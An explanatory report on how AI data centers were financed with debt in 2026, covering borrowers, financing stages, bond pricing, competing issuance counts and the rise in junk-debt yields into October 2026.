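# AI infrastructure debt and the strain on credit markets in October 2026

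## How AI data centers are paid for with borrowed money

In late October 2026, borrowing was becoming harder and more expensive for companies that build AI data centers. At least 18 data-center financings in the lower-rated debt markets offered buyers annual returns of 10% or more, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), and more than 30 bankers, fund managers and other financiers told reporters that raising money had become clearly harder within a few months. The largest technology companies still raised tens of billions of dollars that week.

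A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. AI data centers hold specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), used for training AI models and answering users' requests. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that the world will spend about $2.9 trillion on data centers through 2028, including land, buildings, power equipment and hardware. Large cloud companies can cover roughly $1.4 trillion of that from their own cash flow, according to the bank's figures as reported in *How Data Center ABS and CMBS Fit in a Broader Financing Ecosystem* (Callahan, 2026). The other $1.5 trillion has to come from outside funding.

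### Who borrows, and what they repay from

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and technology companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Most lists also include Oracle, which is smaller and has a weaker credit rating. A hyperscaler repays its bonds with money from its whole business, such as advertising, retail, software and cloud services. Its bondholders therefore still get their interest if one of its data centers stands empty, although its shareholders lose money.

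A neocloud, such as CoreWeave, buys AI chips, usually with borrowed money, and rents out the computing power. The bond manager PIMCO distinguishes neoclouds, which sell computing only for AI, from hyperscalers, which sell it for every use. Without income from other kinds of computing, a neocloud repays its debt from its AI contracts, and a few customers often provide most of its income.

Developers borrow to build data centers, lease them to tenants, and repay the loans from the rent. Rent depends more on electrical capacity than on floor space. CREFC's *Data Center E-Primer* (2026), a guide from a trade body for commercial-property lenders, puts the rent on a building with a single large technology tenant at $100 to $150 a month per kilowatt, on leases of 10 to 15 years. At those rates, a 100-megawatt building brings in $120 million to $180 million a year.

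AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell subscriptions and metered use of their models, have raised much of their money from shareholders. They matter to lenders mainly as customers of neoclouds and developers, which borrow against the labs' promises to pay for computing power. *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (董) reported that Anthropic's draft listing documents showed more than $500 billion of commitments for computing and infrastructure. It is less clear how well the labs can keep their promises. *Banks are pulling back* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic's free cash flow turned positive in the third quarter of 2026, while *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) noted that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

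Financing one data center can involve several of these companies. *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a deal in which the developer TeraWulf sold junk bonds (bonds rated below investment grade) to build a data center. Fluidstack, a neocloud, agreed to lease it. Google then promised to cover Fluidstack's rent under certain conditions, and received rights to buy shares in return. According to Creditflux, TeraWulf raised $3.2 billion this way. Google's promise is an example of credit support, which is a guarantee, lease or other undertaking from a stronger company that helps a weaker one borrow.

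### One data center, from land to full operation

Suppose a developer plans a 100-megawatt data center and expects the building, with its power and cooling equipment, to cost $1 billion (an illustrative figure). It first buys land and applies for a grid connection, which CREFC estimates takes three to five years in northern Virginia. The developer pays for most of this stage itself because there is no building or rent to lend against yet. A developer with several projects under way can also borrow through its parent company by pledging its stakes in those projects.

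The developer then takes out a construction loan through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that owns the site. Lenders to the SPV can seize the project if it fails but have little or no claim on the developer's other assets. CREFC reports that senior loans, which have first claim on the project, cover 55% to 65% of construction costs. Lenders charge 2 to 3 percentage points over SOFR, the benchmark overnight rate for dollar lending, and typically want tenants for about 60% of the capacity before they commit. Riskier financing, which is repaid after the senior loan and earns 12% to 15%, covers another 15% to 25% of costs. In the example, banks could lend $600 million, the investors repaid after them could provide $200 million, and the developer could put in $200 million.

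The largest sums change hands during construction. Gordon Beck, a managing director at Barclays, says in GlobalCapital's *Data centre boom offers acid test for Europe’s capital markets* that "the meat of the financing" falls in this period, which lasts roughly two years. Actual loans can be much larger than the example. The Japanese bank MUFG and JPMorgan led $38 billion of financing for two Oracle projects, according to 董's article.

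Some developers borrow from bond and loan investors instead of, or alongside, banks. Callahan finds that corporate bonds have largely funded AI data centers with a single tenant, often before construction ends. Junk bonds usually pay a fixed rate. Leveraged loans, which also go to junk-rated or heavily indebted borrowers, usually pay a floating rate, and the banks that arrange them sell most of the debt to funds. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reported that CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner building a data center for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions to sell $2.3 billion of junk bonds in 2026. In October, Volta Infrastructure Holdings sought a $5 billion leveraged loan for a project in Norway with Anthropic's backing. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) treated the loan as a test of lenders' confidence.

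The chips, servers and racks in an AI data center are worth almost four times as much as the building, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, so a $1 billion building would hold nearly $4 billion of equipment. A hyperscaler that leases a building usually installs its own equipment, while a neocloud borrows against the chips. These loans last five years at most, and the borrower repays them gradually over that time, because new chips soon outclass old ones, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The equipment debt is therefore due long before the lease on the building ends.

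Once the tenant has moved in and pays rent, the risk of construction delays and cost overruns has passed, and the developer can replace the construction loan with cheaper, longer debt. One common option is an asset-backed security (ABS), a bond repaid from the rents of a set of data centers. The developer transfers the buildings and leases to a trust, which can add buildings and sell more bonds as the business grows. Another is a commercial mortgage-backed security (CMBS), which is backed by a mortgage on particular buildings and leaves more of the principal to repay at the end. Neither market suits the largest campuses. Callahan cites average deal sizes of about $600 million for ABS and $1.2 billion for CMBS, so the $600 million construction loan in the example would fit, but a $38 billion loan would be too large for a single deal.

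Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers, can finance any of these stages. ArentFox Schiff attributes its appeal to speed, tailored terms and lenders' willingness to lend more against a project than banks will. The best-known case is Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana. In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of an SPV that owns the campus, and Meta kept 20%. The SPV raised more than $27 billion of debt, with PIMCO as the lead investor, and leases the campus to Meta.

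Hyperscalers also issue bonds outside this sequence, borrowing in their own names without pledging any particular building and spending the money as they like. Meta also did this in October 2025, selling $30 billion of bonds after investors placed $125 billion of orders, according to Eufinger and Sakasai's *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*.

### Price, yield, spread, rating and default insurance

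A bond's payments are fixed, but its price changes as investors trade it. Par is the face value, which traders quote as 100 cents on the dollar. The coupon is the yearly interest as a share of face value. An investor who buys a five-year bond with a 9% coupon at par and holds it for all five years earns 9% a year.

Now suppose buyers become nervous and the price drops to 80 cents. A new buyer collects 9 cents a year on an outlay of 80, which is already 11.25%, and also gains 20 cents when the borrower repays the full 100. The yield rolls both into one annual rate: the rate at which the remaining payments, discounted back to today, add up to the price. At 15%, the sum is

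9/1.15 + 9/1.15² + 9/1.15³ + 9/1.15⁴ + 109/1.15⁵ ≈ 79.9

so a price of about 80 means a yield of about 15%. CoreWeave's debt passed that yield in mid-October 2026, according to Mills.

The borrower in the example still pays only 9 cents a year on its old bond, and the investors who bought at par bear the loss in value. But when the borrower needs new money, few people will lend to it at 9% if its existing bonds offer 15%. It may also have to sell new debt below par to attract buyers. CleanSpark's bonds carried a coupon of 7.875% and sold at 98.5 cents on the dollar, so investors earned somewhat more than the coupon.

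The buyer earns the 15% yield only if the borrower pays in full, and a high yield usually means that investors doubt it will. If the borrower in the example pays two coupons and then defaults, and creditors recover 40 cents on the dollar, the buyer who paid 80 cents gets back a total of 58 cents.

The spread is the part of the yield above that of a government bond of similar length. If five-year US Treasuries paid 5%, the bond in the example would have a spread of 10 percentage points, or 1,000 basis points. Spreads help distinguish a rise in all interest rates from a loss of confidence in one borrower. In October 2025, Meta's own 30-year bonds paid 98 basis points over Treasuries, while the Hyperion debt, which matures in 2049, paid about 225. On $27 billion, the difference is initially about $340 million a year. The comparison is rough because the Hyperion principal is repaid gradually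 and the maturities differ. Still, Meta plausibly pays most of the difference for a structure that lets it avoid recording the SPV's debt as its own and leave the lease, though it may then have to compensate investors if the campus has lost value.

Rating agencies such as S&P Global and Moody's grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay their debt. On S&P's scale, grades from AAA down to BBB- are investment grade, and everything lower is high yield, or junk. Many insurers and funds are allowed to hold little or no junk debt. In October 2025, Microsoft had the top grade, AAA, and Oracle had BBB+, three steps above junk, according to CREFC. Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* places many electric utilities in the BBB range and some data-center operators in junk. An agency can also revise a company's outlook without changing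 its grade, as S&P did on October 30, 2026, when it moved Meta's outlook from stable to negative.

Credit default swaps (CDS) give a quicker reading. The buyer of a CDS pays a yearly premium and collects if a named borrower defaults. At a price of 200 basis points, protection on $10 million of debt costs $200,000 a year. 金融界 reported that Oracle's CDS, which investors treat as a gauge of worry about the whole AI boom, reached a record price in October 2026. The price can also rise without default becoming more likely, because banks that have lent heavily to a company buy CDS to protect themselves, and they push the price up when many of them buy at once.

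### Why companies with plenty of cash began to borrow

Until 2024, the big technology companies were among those that borrowed least in the investment-grade market. Cash from customers covered both their capital spending (money for buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment) and their payouts to shareholders. Eufinger and Sakasai find that the companies' bond sales jumped from $20 billion to $109 billion in 2025, with about $90 billion of that in the last four months of the year.

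Hyperscalers are borrowing because their capital spending is growing faster than their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it pays for new equipment. The research group Epoch AI fitted trends to quarterly accounts from 2023 to early 2026 and found that capital spending grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. At those rates, the ratio of spending to cash flow rises by 38% a year, and a company that spends half its operating cash flow on equipment would be spending all of it a little over two years later. Epoch AI expected the hyperscalers' combined spending to overtake their combined cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), it did so in the second quarter.

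Free cash flow is what remains of operating cash flow after capital spending. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, collected the third-quarter results of the four biggest spenders, whose methods of calculation differ somewhat:

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Latest full-year capital-spending guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
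| Meta | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |

Capital spending exceeded operating cash flow at Alphabet and Meta sooner than Epoch AI's trend had projected, which was early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. A single quarter can be misleading, though. Alphabet's free cash flow included a $5.2 billion European Union fine, without which it would have been about −$3.9 billion. Meta fell narrowly short, generating $32.8 billion of operating cash and spending $34.9 billion. Microsoft's surplus was larger than it would otherwise have been because some outside suppliers delivered data-center capacity late, which delayed spending. Amazon's shortfall looks the least likely to be a one-quarter distortion, because over twelve months its free cash flow went from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion.

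These companies have plenty of customers. Cloud revenue in the quarter rose 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Alphabet from a year earlier. But they have to pay for each data center while they build it, they earn the money back over many years, and they keep starting new ones. Together the four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to industry analyst Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

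Hyperscalers also rely on other companies' borrowing. When a hyperscaler signs a lease for an unbuilt data center, the developer uses the lease to borrow the money for construction. PIMCO added up $822 billion of future lease commitments in hyperscalers' filings that were not yet on their balance sheets, up from $675 billion at the end of February 2026. Technology companies paid for 80% of data-center development themselves in 2021, but by 2025, according to CREFC, 60% of it involved institutional investors' money.

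JPMorgan warned in December 2025 that a flood of such financing "could cause supply indigestion" (Treasury & Risk, 2025). The need for it will not end soon, since S&P expects the combined free operating cash flow of six companies it classes as hyperscalers, including Oracle and SpaceX, to be negative in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

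## How much AI debt was issued in 2026, and why the counts differ

Companies raised about $466 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to Morgan Stanley, compared with $216 billion in all of 2025. 高 reported the largest borrowers' share of that debt and the currencies it was issued in in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Other totals published during the year range from $22 billion to nearly $650 billion, but few contradict each other because they mostly cover different borrowers, kinds of debt or months.

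### Morgan Stanley's running total

Morgan Stanley's count was $236 billion on May 31, four times the figure for the same months of 2025, as Ajmera reported in *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026). Issuance was $113 billion in June, the most of any month, and $23 billion in September. That leaves $94 billion for July and August together. 高 writes that issuance fell every month after June, so it must have been between $47 billion and $71 billion in July and between $23 billion and $47 billion in August.

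These estimates combine two Morgan Stanley reports, and the bank may have revised its spring figures in between. In Morgan Stanley's June 18 podcast, *Inside the AI Debt Surge* (2026), credit strategist Vishwas Patkar still put the total for the year so far at close to $250 billion. Either about $100 billion of deals followed in the last 12 days of June or, more likely, Patkar was using data a few weeks old. The July and August estimates could therefore be somewhat off. The steep fall is more certain, since the June and September figures come from the same report.

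The series covers investment-grade bonds, junk bonds, leveraged loans, ABS and CMBS. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX sold about $254 billion of the $466 billion, more than half. Roughly $72 billion of their debt was in currencies other than the dollar. The hyperscalers borrowed only in dollars and euros in 2025, but in 2026 they also sold bonds in pounds, yen, Swiss francs, and Canadian and Australian dollars.

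Everyone else raised about $212 billion. Junk bonds probably made up about $55 billion of that, based on a total 董 reported in early October, and ABS and CMBS probably made up about $20 billion. The remaining $137 billion or so would be leveraged loans, chip companies' bonds, and investment-grade bonds that finance a single data center. This split is rough because the $55 billion may not follow Morgan Stanley's definitions.

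Morgan Stanley's forecasts rose as borrowing grew. In July 2025, its *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap* forecast a leading role for private credit, with "manageable bond issuance" from companies. By early 2026 the bank expected hyperscalers and related infrastructure companies to issue $400 billion during the year, according to Cambridge Associates. In June it forecast nearly $570 billion for all AI-related debt, although Patkar said about $500 billion eight days later. Patkar's figure was double the total at that point, so it is probably the rougher of the two. With $466 billion raised by the end of September, reaching $570 billion would take another $104 billion in the last three months, or about $35 billion a month.

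### Why other totals are higher or lower

AI-linked debt has no standard definition. The Information reported in *AI Data Center Debt Is Showing Up Everywhere* that analysts have only recently begun to separate it from other debt. A CoreWeave bond clearly belongs in the count, but it is less obvious how much of an Amazon bond does, since Amazon can spend the money on warehouses. Banks generally count the whole bond, so their totals include some money that won't be spent on AI.

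Even two broad counts can differ by a lot. In Goldman Sachs' *How AI Debt Is Reshaping the Credit Market* (2026), recorded on August 3, Amanda Lynam, the bank's head of credit strategy research, estimated nearly $500 billion of AI-related debt so far that year. If the July estimate above is right, Morgan Stanley's total at the end of July was about $396 billion to $420 billion, roughly $80 billion to $100 billion lower. Neither bank has explained the gap, but Lynam was counting what she called "the broader AI ecosystem", which may include suppliers or private deals that Morgan Stanley leaves out.

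Counts of hyperscaler debt are much lower because they exclude neoclouds, developers and most project companies. Goldman's count was $194 billion in early August. Citi's *How Does Debt Demand Affect AI Investors?* (2026) reports more than $200 billion by September 1. Both are consistent with Morgan Stanley's $254 billion at the end of September, which is a later count and may cover different companies.

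The rating agency Fitch counted roughly $182 billion of investment-grade bonds from six companies, according to The Next Web's *An AI correction is now a top global credit risk, Fitch says* (2026). The six include the chip designer Nvidia but not Microsoft. Fitch's total matches Morgan Stanley's $254 billion minus the $72 billion in other currencies only by coincidence, since the two counts cover different companies and Fitch published its figure in July.

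In early October, 董, summarizing reporting by The Information, wrote that hyperscalers had issued nearly $160 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026. This is lower than Goldman's figure from August, most likely because it leaves out bonds in currencies other than the dollar. Morgan Stanley counted about $132 billion in the investment-grade market for the four strongest companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft). Adding Oracle and SpaceX brings the dollar total to about $182 billion, so $160 billion would fit a group somewhere in between.

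Data-center ABS and CMBS are a small part of the total. Carolyn Campbell, an ABS strategist at Morgan Stanley, counted about $22 billion issued by October, barely level with the same period of 2025, 金融界 reported. Morgan Stanley began the year expecting more than $30 billion and later cut its forecast to $25–30 billion. Most new money in 2026 went to hyperscalers or to campuses still under construction, which these bonds rarely finance.

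| Source | Amount | Period in 2026 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, in Ajmera | $236 billion | to May 31 | AI-related debt worldwide |
| Morgan Stanley, in 高 | $466 billion | to September 30 | the same series |
| Morgan Stanley, in 高 | $254 billion | to September 30 | six large companies, all currencies |
| Goldman Sachs | nearly $500 billion | to early August | AI-related debt, broadly defined |
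| Goldman Sachs | $194 billion | to early August | hyperscalers' own debt worldwide |
| Citi | over $200 billion | to about September 1 | hyperscalers' debt |
| Fitch, in The Next Web | about $182 billion | reported in July | investment-grade bonds of six companies, including Nvidia |
| The Information, in 董 | nearly $160 billion | reported in early October | hyperscalers' investment-grade bonds |
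| The Information, in 董 | about $55 billion | reported in early October | AI-related junk bonds |
| Morgan Stanley, in 金融界 | about $22 billion | to October | data-center ABS and CMBS |

The rows overlap, so adding them together would count many bonds two or three times.

Forecasts for the full year vary for similar reasons. Goldman expected hyperscalers to borrow about $250 billion directly in 2026, not counting debt raised for individual projects. It assumed that they would borrow a third of their capital spending, up from 27% in 2025. In late November the Bank of England said that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Goldman's forecast was almost four months old by then, and the six companies in Morgan Stanley's count had passed $250 billion by the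 end of September. The Swiss bank UBS forecast a much larger total for 2026, over $900 billion, in Treasury & Risk's *Big Tech's AI Debt Wave Threatens to Swamp Credit Markets* (2025), but that covered all debt from technology companies, including debt unrelated to AI.

The $500 billion figure is especially easy to misread because sources use it for different things. Goldman used it for the AI-related debt already issued by August, while Patkar gave it as a forecast for 2026. The trading firm Citadel Securities also forecast $500 billion of debt, but by 2028 and for AI chips alone, across public and private markets, according to Benzinga's *AI Chip Boom Could Spark $500 Billion Borrowing Frenzy, Citadel Securities Says* (2026).

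### Private loans, undrawn loans and debt outstanding

All of these totals probably miss some borrowing. When a bank keeps a construction loan, or a private fund lends directly to a developer, nobody has to publish the terms. The categories in 高's account of the Morgan Stanley series do not include such loans, though Morgan Stanley may capture some of the larger ones. Goldman expects much of the future lending to come from private markets and estimates that private funds of all kinds have $4.5 trillion left to invest. If Goldman is right, public counts will miss a growing share of AI debt. Published company accounts can also omit some of it.

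Counting loans when they are signed can make the total look too high. If banks agree to lend a developer $600 million and pay it out over two years as construction proceeds, a count of signed deals includes all $600 million on the first day, even if the developer has drawn only $100 million by the end of the year. Announcements usually give the full amount, so the $38 billion reported for two Oracle projects may be more than the borrower has received or owes so far. Bonds are simpler, since investors normally hand over all the money at the start.

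Issuance also differs from the amount companies owe. If the developer later sells $600 million of ABS to repay the construction loan, it has issued $1.2 billion of debt in total but owes only $600 million. As companies refinance more construction loans, issuance could stay high even if they start few new projects.

AI's share of the bond market depends on whether one counts new bonds or all outstanding bonds. In the dollar investment-grade market, more than $1 trillion of bonds are issued each year and more than $10 trillion are outstanding, according to Citi. By Goldman's count, AI-related companies supplied about 1% of new investment-grade bonds in 2024, 7% in 2025 and 18% in the first seven months of 2026. Their share of all outstanding bonds is smaller and changes more slowly. Goldman also calculated that hyperscalers could add $510 billion to their outstanding dollar bonds before each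 owed as much in that market as the largest US banks do. The calculation does not estimate how soon they will borrow that amount.

### Why issuance fell after June

Hyperscalers stopped selling bonds in the US market in September, and Morgan Stanley recorded no AI-related investment-grade issuance there that month. Amazon did sell £4.25 billion of sterling bonds. Riskier companies continued to borrow. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank sold about $10 billion of junk bonds, and the data-center operator Crusoe took out a loan of about $500 million. Junk bonds and leveraged loans made up about $14 billion of the month's $23 billion in AI debt.

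Morgan Stanley called this a pause and, according to 高's summary, attributed it mainly to hyperscalers trying to space out their debt sales after heavy borrowing in the first half of the year. It also cited developers' trouble getting permits and power, political opposition to new sites, and higher interest rates, which meant that some project deals needed renegotiating. The bank did not think that borrowers' finances had worsened or that investors had run out of money. It expected more issuance in the fourth quarter than September's pace implied, but without a late surge like the one in 2025, when firms along the AI supply chain raised 40% of a $165 billion total in November alone, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Tech Cowboys, Slow Your Credit Binge. But Don't Stop* (2025).

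The explanation is plausible for hyperscalers, since six companies that had raised a quarter of a trillion dollars in nine months could easily go a month without borrowing. But investor demand had been weakening before the pause. Zach Ablon, who heads Goldman's credit sales desk, said that about 15 insurers had each placed orders of at least $50 million for the 30-year portions of large AI bond sales early in 2026, and only about half as many did so by the end of the second quarter. Weaker demand gives companies a reason to wait, so it may have contributed to the pause along with borrowers' schedules. Morgan Stanley also discloses that it does business with companies it covers, which is a reason not to rely on its interpretation alone.

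In October the pattern reversed. Large companies returned, and overall corporate bond sales passed their pandemic-era record by October 27, according to *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026). But AI-related junk bonds and leveraged loans fell from about $14 billion to $5 billion, and Volta's loan accounted for the entire $5 billion, as 金融界's *10月仅50亿美元！AI杠杆融资突然遇冷* (2026) reported on November 11. This drop isn't visible in the overall total because one large bond sale by Amazon or Meta can offset several developers' failure to borrow.

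That November article also gives a Morgan Stanley total of $646 billion for the year to date. If the bank's definition had not changed, companies would have raised $180 billion since the end of September, far more than in June and about 70% of what the six largest borrowers had raised in the previous nine months. That is hard to reconcile with Morgan Stanley's expectation of a modest recovery. The bank may have widened its definition, since the article describes the total as AI and data-center debt, but the article compares it with the same $216 billion for 2025, which suggests the definition is unchanged. Someone could also have swapped digits in 466, but the article describes the total as about three times the 2025 figure, which fits only $646 billion. Until the total can be checked against Morgan Stanley's own figures, $466 billion through September is the safer number. If $646 billion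 is correct, 2026 issuance had already passed the June forecast by $76 billion with more than seven weeks left in the year.

Morgan Stanley was more cautious about junk-rated borrowers in November than it had been in early October. It expected their issuance to stay low through year-end because borrowing costs were high and projects risked delays. It also thought power and permits could become harder to obtain after the US midterm elections. To borrow, developers might have to pay lenders more for construction risk, repay more of the loan before refinancing it, or find tenants with better credit. In August, Morgan Stanley's *Shifts in Credit Markets for the AI Buildout* (2026) had already described higher borrowing costs as a natural limit on these companies' issuance, but a weak one on issuance by the strongest hyperscalers.

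Goldman still expected borrowing to grow in 2027. As of early October, it forecast that the six companies it counts as hyperscalers would make $1.4 trillion of capital expenditures that year, above the average forecast of $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion from other analysts. It expected hyperscalers to borrow 35% of their capital spending in 2027, a share it thought would be the peak, and other companies to raise another $300 billion for data centers and similar projects. Much of that $300 billion would have to come from the junk-bond and loan markets that slowed most in October.

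## How borrowing costs rose to double digits

Early in 2026, junk-rated companies could still borrow cheaply to build AI data centers. In February, Black Pearl Compute, a subsidiary of the bitcoin miner Cipher Mining, offered $2 billion of five-year bonds to finance a Texas site that Amazon had agreed to lease. Investors placed $13 billion in orders, according to The Block's *Cipher's AI subsidiary Black Pearl Compute garners $13 billion offers* (2026). The bonds yielded 6.125%, TodayOnChain reported. By mid-October, the neocloud Volta had to offer lenders about 12% on a $5 billion loan.

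Costs did not rise steadily. In April, Core Scientific, which builds data centers for CoreWeave, sold $3.3 billion of bonds with a 7.75% coupon at 99.25 cents on the dollar, according to Cooley's *Core Scientific Prices $3.3 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2026). In June, Applied Digital, which also leases data centers to CoreWeave, sold $1.59 billion of bonds at par with a lower coupon of 7%, as Prior reported in *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Prices $1.59 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2026). Yields on AI companies' junk bonds were still falling that month, according to The Next Web. By August, data centers' cost of debt was rising, and Fu and Gaw's *Debt markets preach caution on AI as bubble worries grow* (2026) linked the rise to doubts about AI's profitability.

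### Government yields, spreads and discounts

New debt costs more when government yields rise, lenders want a wider spread, or the borrower has to sell below par. A bond's yield already includes the discount, so its spread does too. On a loan, bankers quote the margin over SOFR and the discount separately, so an investor has to add them up.

Rising government yields increased borrowing costs for all borrowers. The ten-year US Treasury yield touched 5.36% in early October and then stayed near 5.3%, its highest level since 2002, as 许 reported in *CDS集体狂飙、“SpaceX们”仍在疯狂借钱！AI债务狂潮还能坚持多久？*. Investment-grade technology bonds yielded about 6% on average in late October, roughly 1.4 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to 金融界.

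Only a small part of that increase seems to reflect worry about AI. By early October, when 董 wrote, the spread on hyperscalers' bonds had widened by about 0.25 points in 2026, compared with 0.04 points for investment-grade bonds as a whole. Higher government yields account for the rest of the increase, which is more than a point. This split is approximate because the technology index includes companies other than hyperscalers and the spread figure predates most of October's selling.

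Buyers of highly rated bonds had nonetheless begun to treat AI borrowers differently. In September they were cautious about AI-related companies' bonds but bid eagerly for those of banks and industrial firms, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). The change is clearer in bonds for single projects than in the average. In July, a company tied to the investment manager BlackRock began selling $12.3 billion of investment-grade bonds for Meta's campus in El Paso, Texas. Its bankers suggested a spread of about 2.875 points over Treasuries, according to Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Kicks Off $12.3 Billion Bond Sale for Meta Data Center* (2026). Nine months earlier, Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana had paid a spread of about 2.25 points on debt of almost the same maturity. If the El Paso bonds sold at the suggested spread, the difference added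 about $77 million a year in interest.

Spreads on junk bonds depended heavily on who would pay the rent on the sites. 董, in *Coreweave是否会引爆美国垃圾债市场？*, reported Morgan Stanley's figures for September 28. The average spread was about 1.5 percentage points for bonds on sites leased to Amazon, about 1.95 where Google backed the neocloud Fluidstack, and about 4 where CoreWeave was the tenant.

Spreads were also wider when the building was further from completion. Applied Digital's oldest bond had a spread of only 2.18 points, even though CoreWeave was the tenant, because the last part of the site was due for delivery at the end of October. Galaxy Digital's bond, for a CoreWeave site that won't be complete until March 2028, had a spread of 5.59 points.

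Discounts became routine at about the same time. All four junk bonds for data centers sold from July to early October went for less than par, compared with three of the ten sold in the previous 12 months, according to Morgan Stanley data in 董's article. If each bond still had a three-in-ten chance of selling at a discount, the chance of four in a row would be less than 1%. This calculation overstates the evidence a little because bonds sold in the same few weeks face the same market, but the change is unlikely to be pure chance.

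The discounts were not unusually deep. Applied Digital had earlier sold 9.25% bonds at 97 cents on the dollar, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which also advised it on a sale of 6.75% bonds at 98. But borrowers could no longer expect to avoid a discount. Connor Minnaar, a portfolio manager at Manulife Investment Management, said investors had accepted deal terms much more readily at the start of the year.

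### Zenith Arc, CleanSpark and Volta

Zenith Arc, a developer backed by Fluidstack and a venture arm of the investment firm Coatue, is building a data center in Oklahoma for the trading firm Jane Street. It sold its bond in mid-August at 99.5 cents on the dollar, a small discount, but the yield rose once trading began. Investors soon demanded a higher yield on it than on older bonds with the same rating, and by September 28 it yielded 11.09%. Lenders have less reason to be confident in Jane Street than in Amazon or Google, and the site's final delivery date is October 2028.

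CleanSpark had a much stronger customer in Meta, whose investment-grade rating might have been enough to satisfy buyers a year earlier. CleanSpark (2026) put the sale at $2.276 billion in its notice of September 18. The five-year bonds had a 7.875% coupon and were priced at 98.5 cents on the dollar, for a yield of 8.25%. CleanSpark also agreed to repay some of the principal before the bonds mature, so that it would have less to refinance.

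The discount cost CleanSpark about $34 million upfront and added less than 0.4 percentage points to the yield. The coupon cost more, at about $179 million a year before any repayments. 董 attributed the concessions to investors' concern about construction, since Meta's good credit helps only if CleanSpark delivers a working building. The Information treated the deal as one of the clearest signs of trouble in financing data centers.

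Investors still placed about $10 billion of orders at that yield, more than four times the amount on offer, according to 东方财富网's *Meta关联数据中心垃圾债因需求火爆而溢价发行* (2026). (The headline wrongly describes the bonds as selling at a premium.) In February, Black Pearl had attracted orders of six and a half times its target while offering about two percentage points less. CleanSpark's sale therefore shows that lenders wanted a higher yield, but it is weak evidence that they were running out of money. Order books can also overstate demand, because investors tend to request more when they expect to receive only part of their order.

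The loan Volta sold on October 15 was a harder test. Two former executives of the investment firm Brookfield founded the company in 2026. It plans to rent out about 36,000 Nvidia GPUs at a site in Norway, where Anthropic has signed up for six years of computing. Volta's lease on the site runs for 16 years, according to The Next Web's *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta’s AI data centre buildout* (2026), so it will need other income for the last ten.

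JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs arranged the loan in two parts. They guaranteed the $1.3 billion that supports Volta's lease, but promised only to try to sell the $3.7 billion chip loan, as 李 reported in *不予兜底！高盛、摩根大通拒绝承销11%高息AI芯片贷，AI融资风险谁来接？*. If buyers had not come forward, Volta would have gone without the money and the banks would not have had to lend it.

The banks first proposed a margin of 6.25 to 6.5 points over SOFR and a price of 97 to 98 cents on the dollar, for a yield of 11.21% to 11.75%. They ended at 6.5 points and 95 cents, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Goldman boost yield on Volta AI loan to lure investors* (2026), which put the final yield above 11%. The yield was probably a little over 12%, since the first proposal implies a benchmark rate of about 4.5%, the margin adds 6.5 points, and the five-cent discount adds roughly 1.2 points a year over the loan's six-year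 life. Volta received $4.75 billion before fees on the $5 billion it owes.

Buyers also won a penalty for early repayment and a provision that changes the interest rate if Volta obtains certain credit ratings. The loan had no rating, which put off managers of collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), funds that sell bonds to pay for pools of loans and are the largest buyers of leveraged loans. A CLO's rules generally limit how many poorly rated loans it can hold, and a manager can't easily tell how much of that limit an unrated loan will use up. Provisions like Volta's usually cut the interest rate if the borrower earns a good rating, which gives it a reason to seek one. They can also raise the rate after a poor rating, to compensate lenders for the extra risk. DiMauro and Hoffman took the provision and the high rate as signs that lenders were nervous.

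| Month in 2026 | Borrower (customer) | Debt and terms | Yield to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Black Pearl (Amazon) | $2 billion bond | 6.125% |
| April | Core Scientific (CoreWeave) | $3.3 billion bond, 7.75% coupon, 99.25 cents | about 7.9% |
| June | Applied Digital (CoreWeave) | $1.59 billion bond, 7% coupon, par | 7% |
| July | CoreWeave | $2.6 billion chip loan, SOFR plus 5.5 points | about 10.4% |
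| August | Zenith Arc (Jane Street) | bond at 99.5 cents | 11.09% in trading by September 28 |
| September | CleanSpark (Meta) | $2.276 billion bond, 7.875% coupon, 98.5 cents | 8.25% |
| October | Volta (Anthropic) | $5 billion loan, SOFR plus 6.5 points, 95 cents | about 12% |

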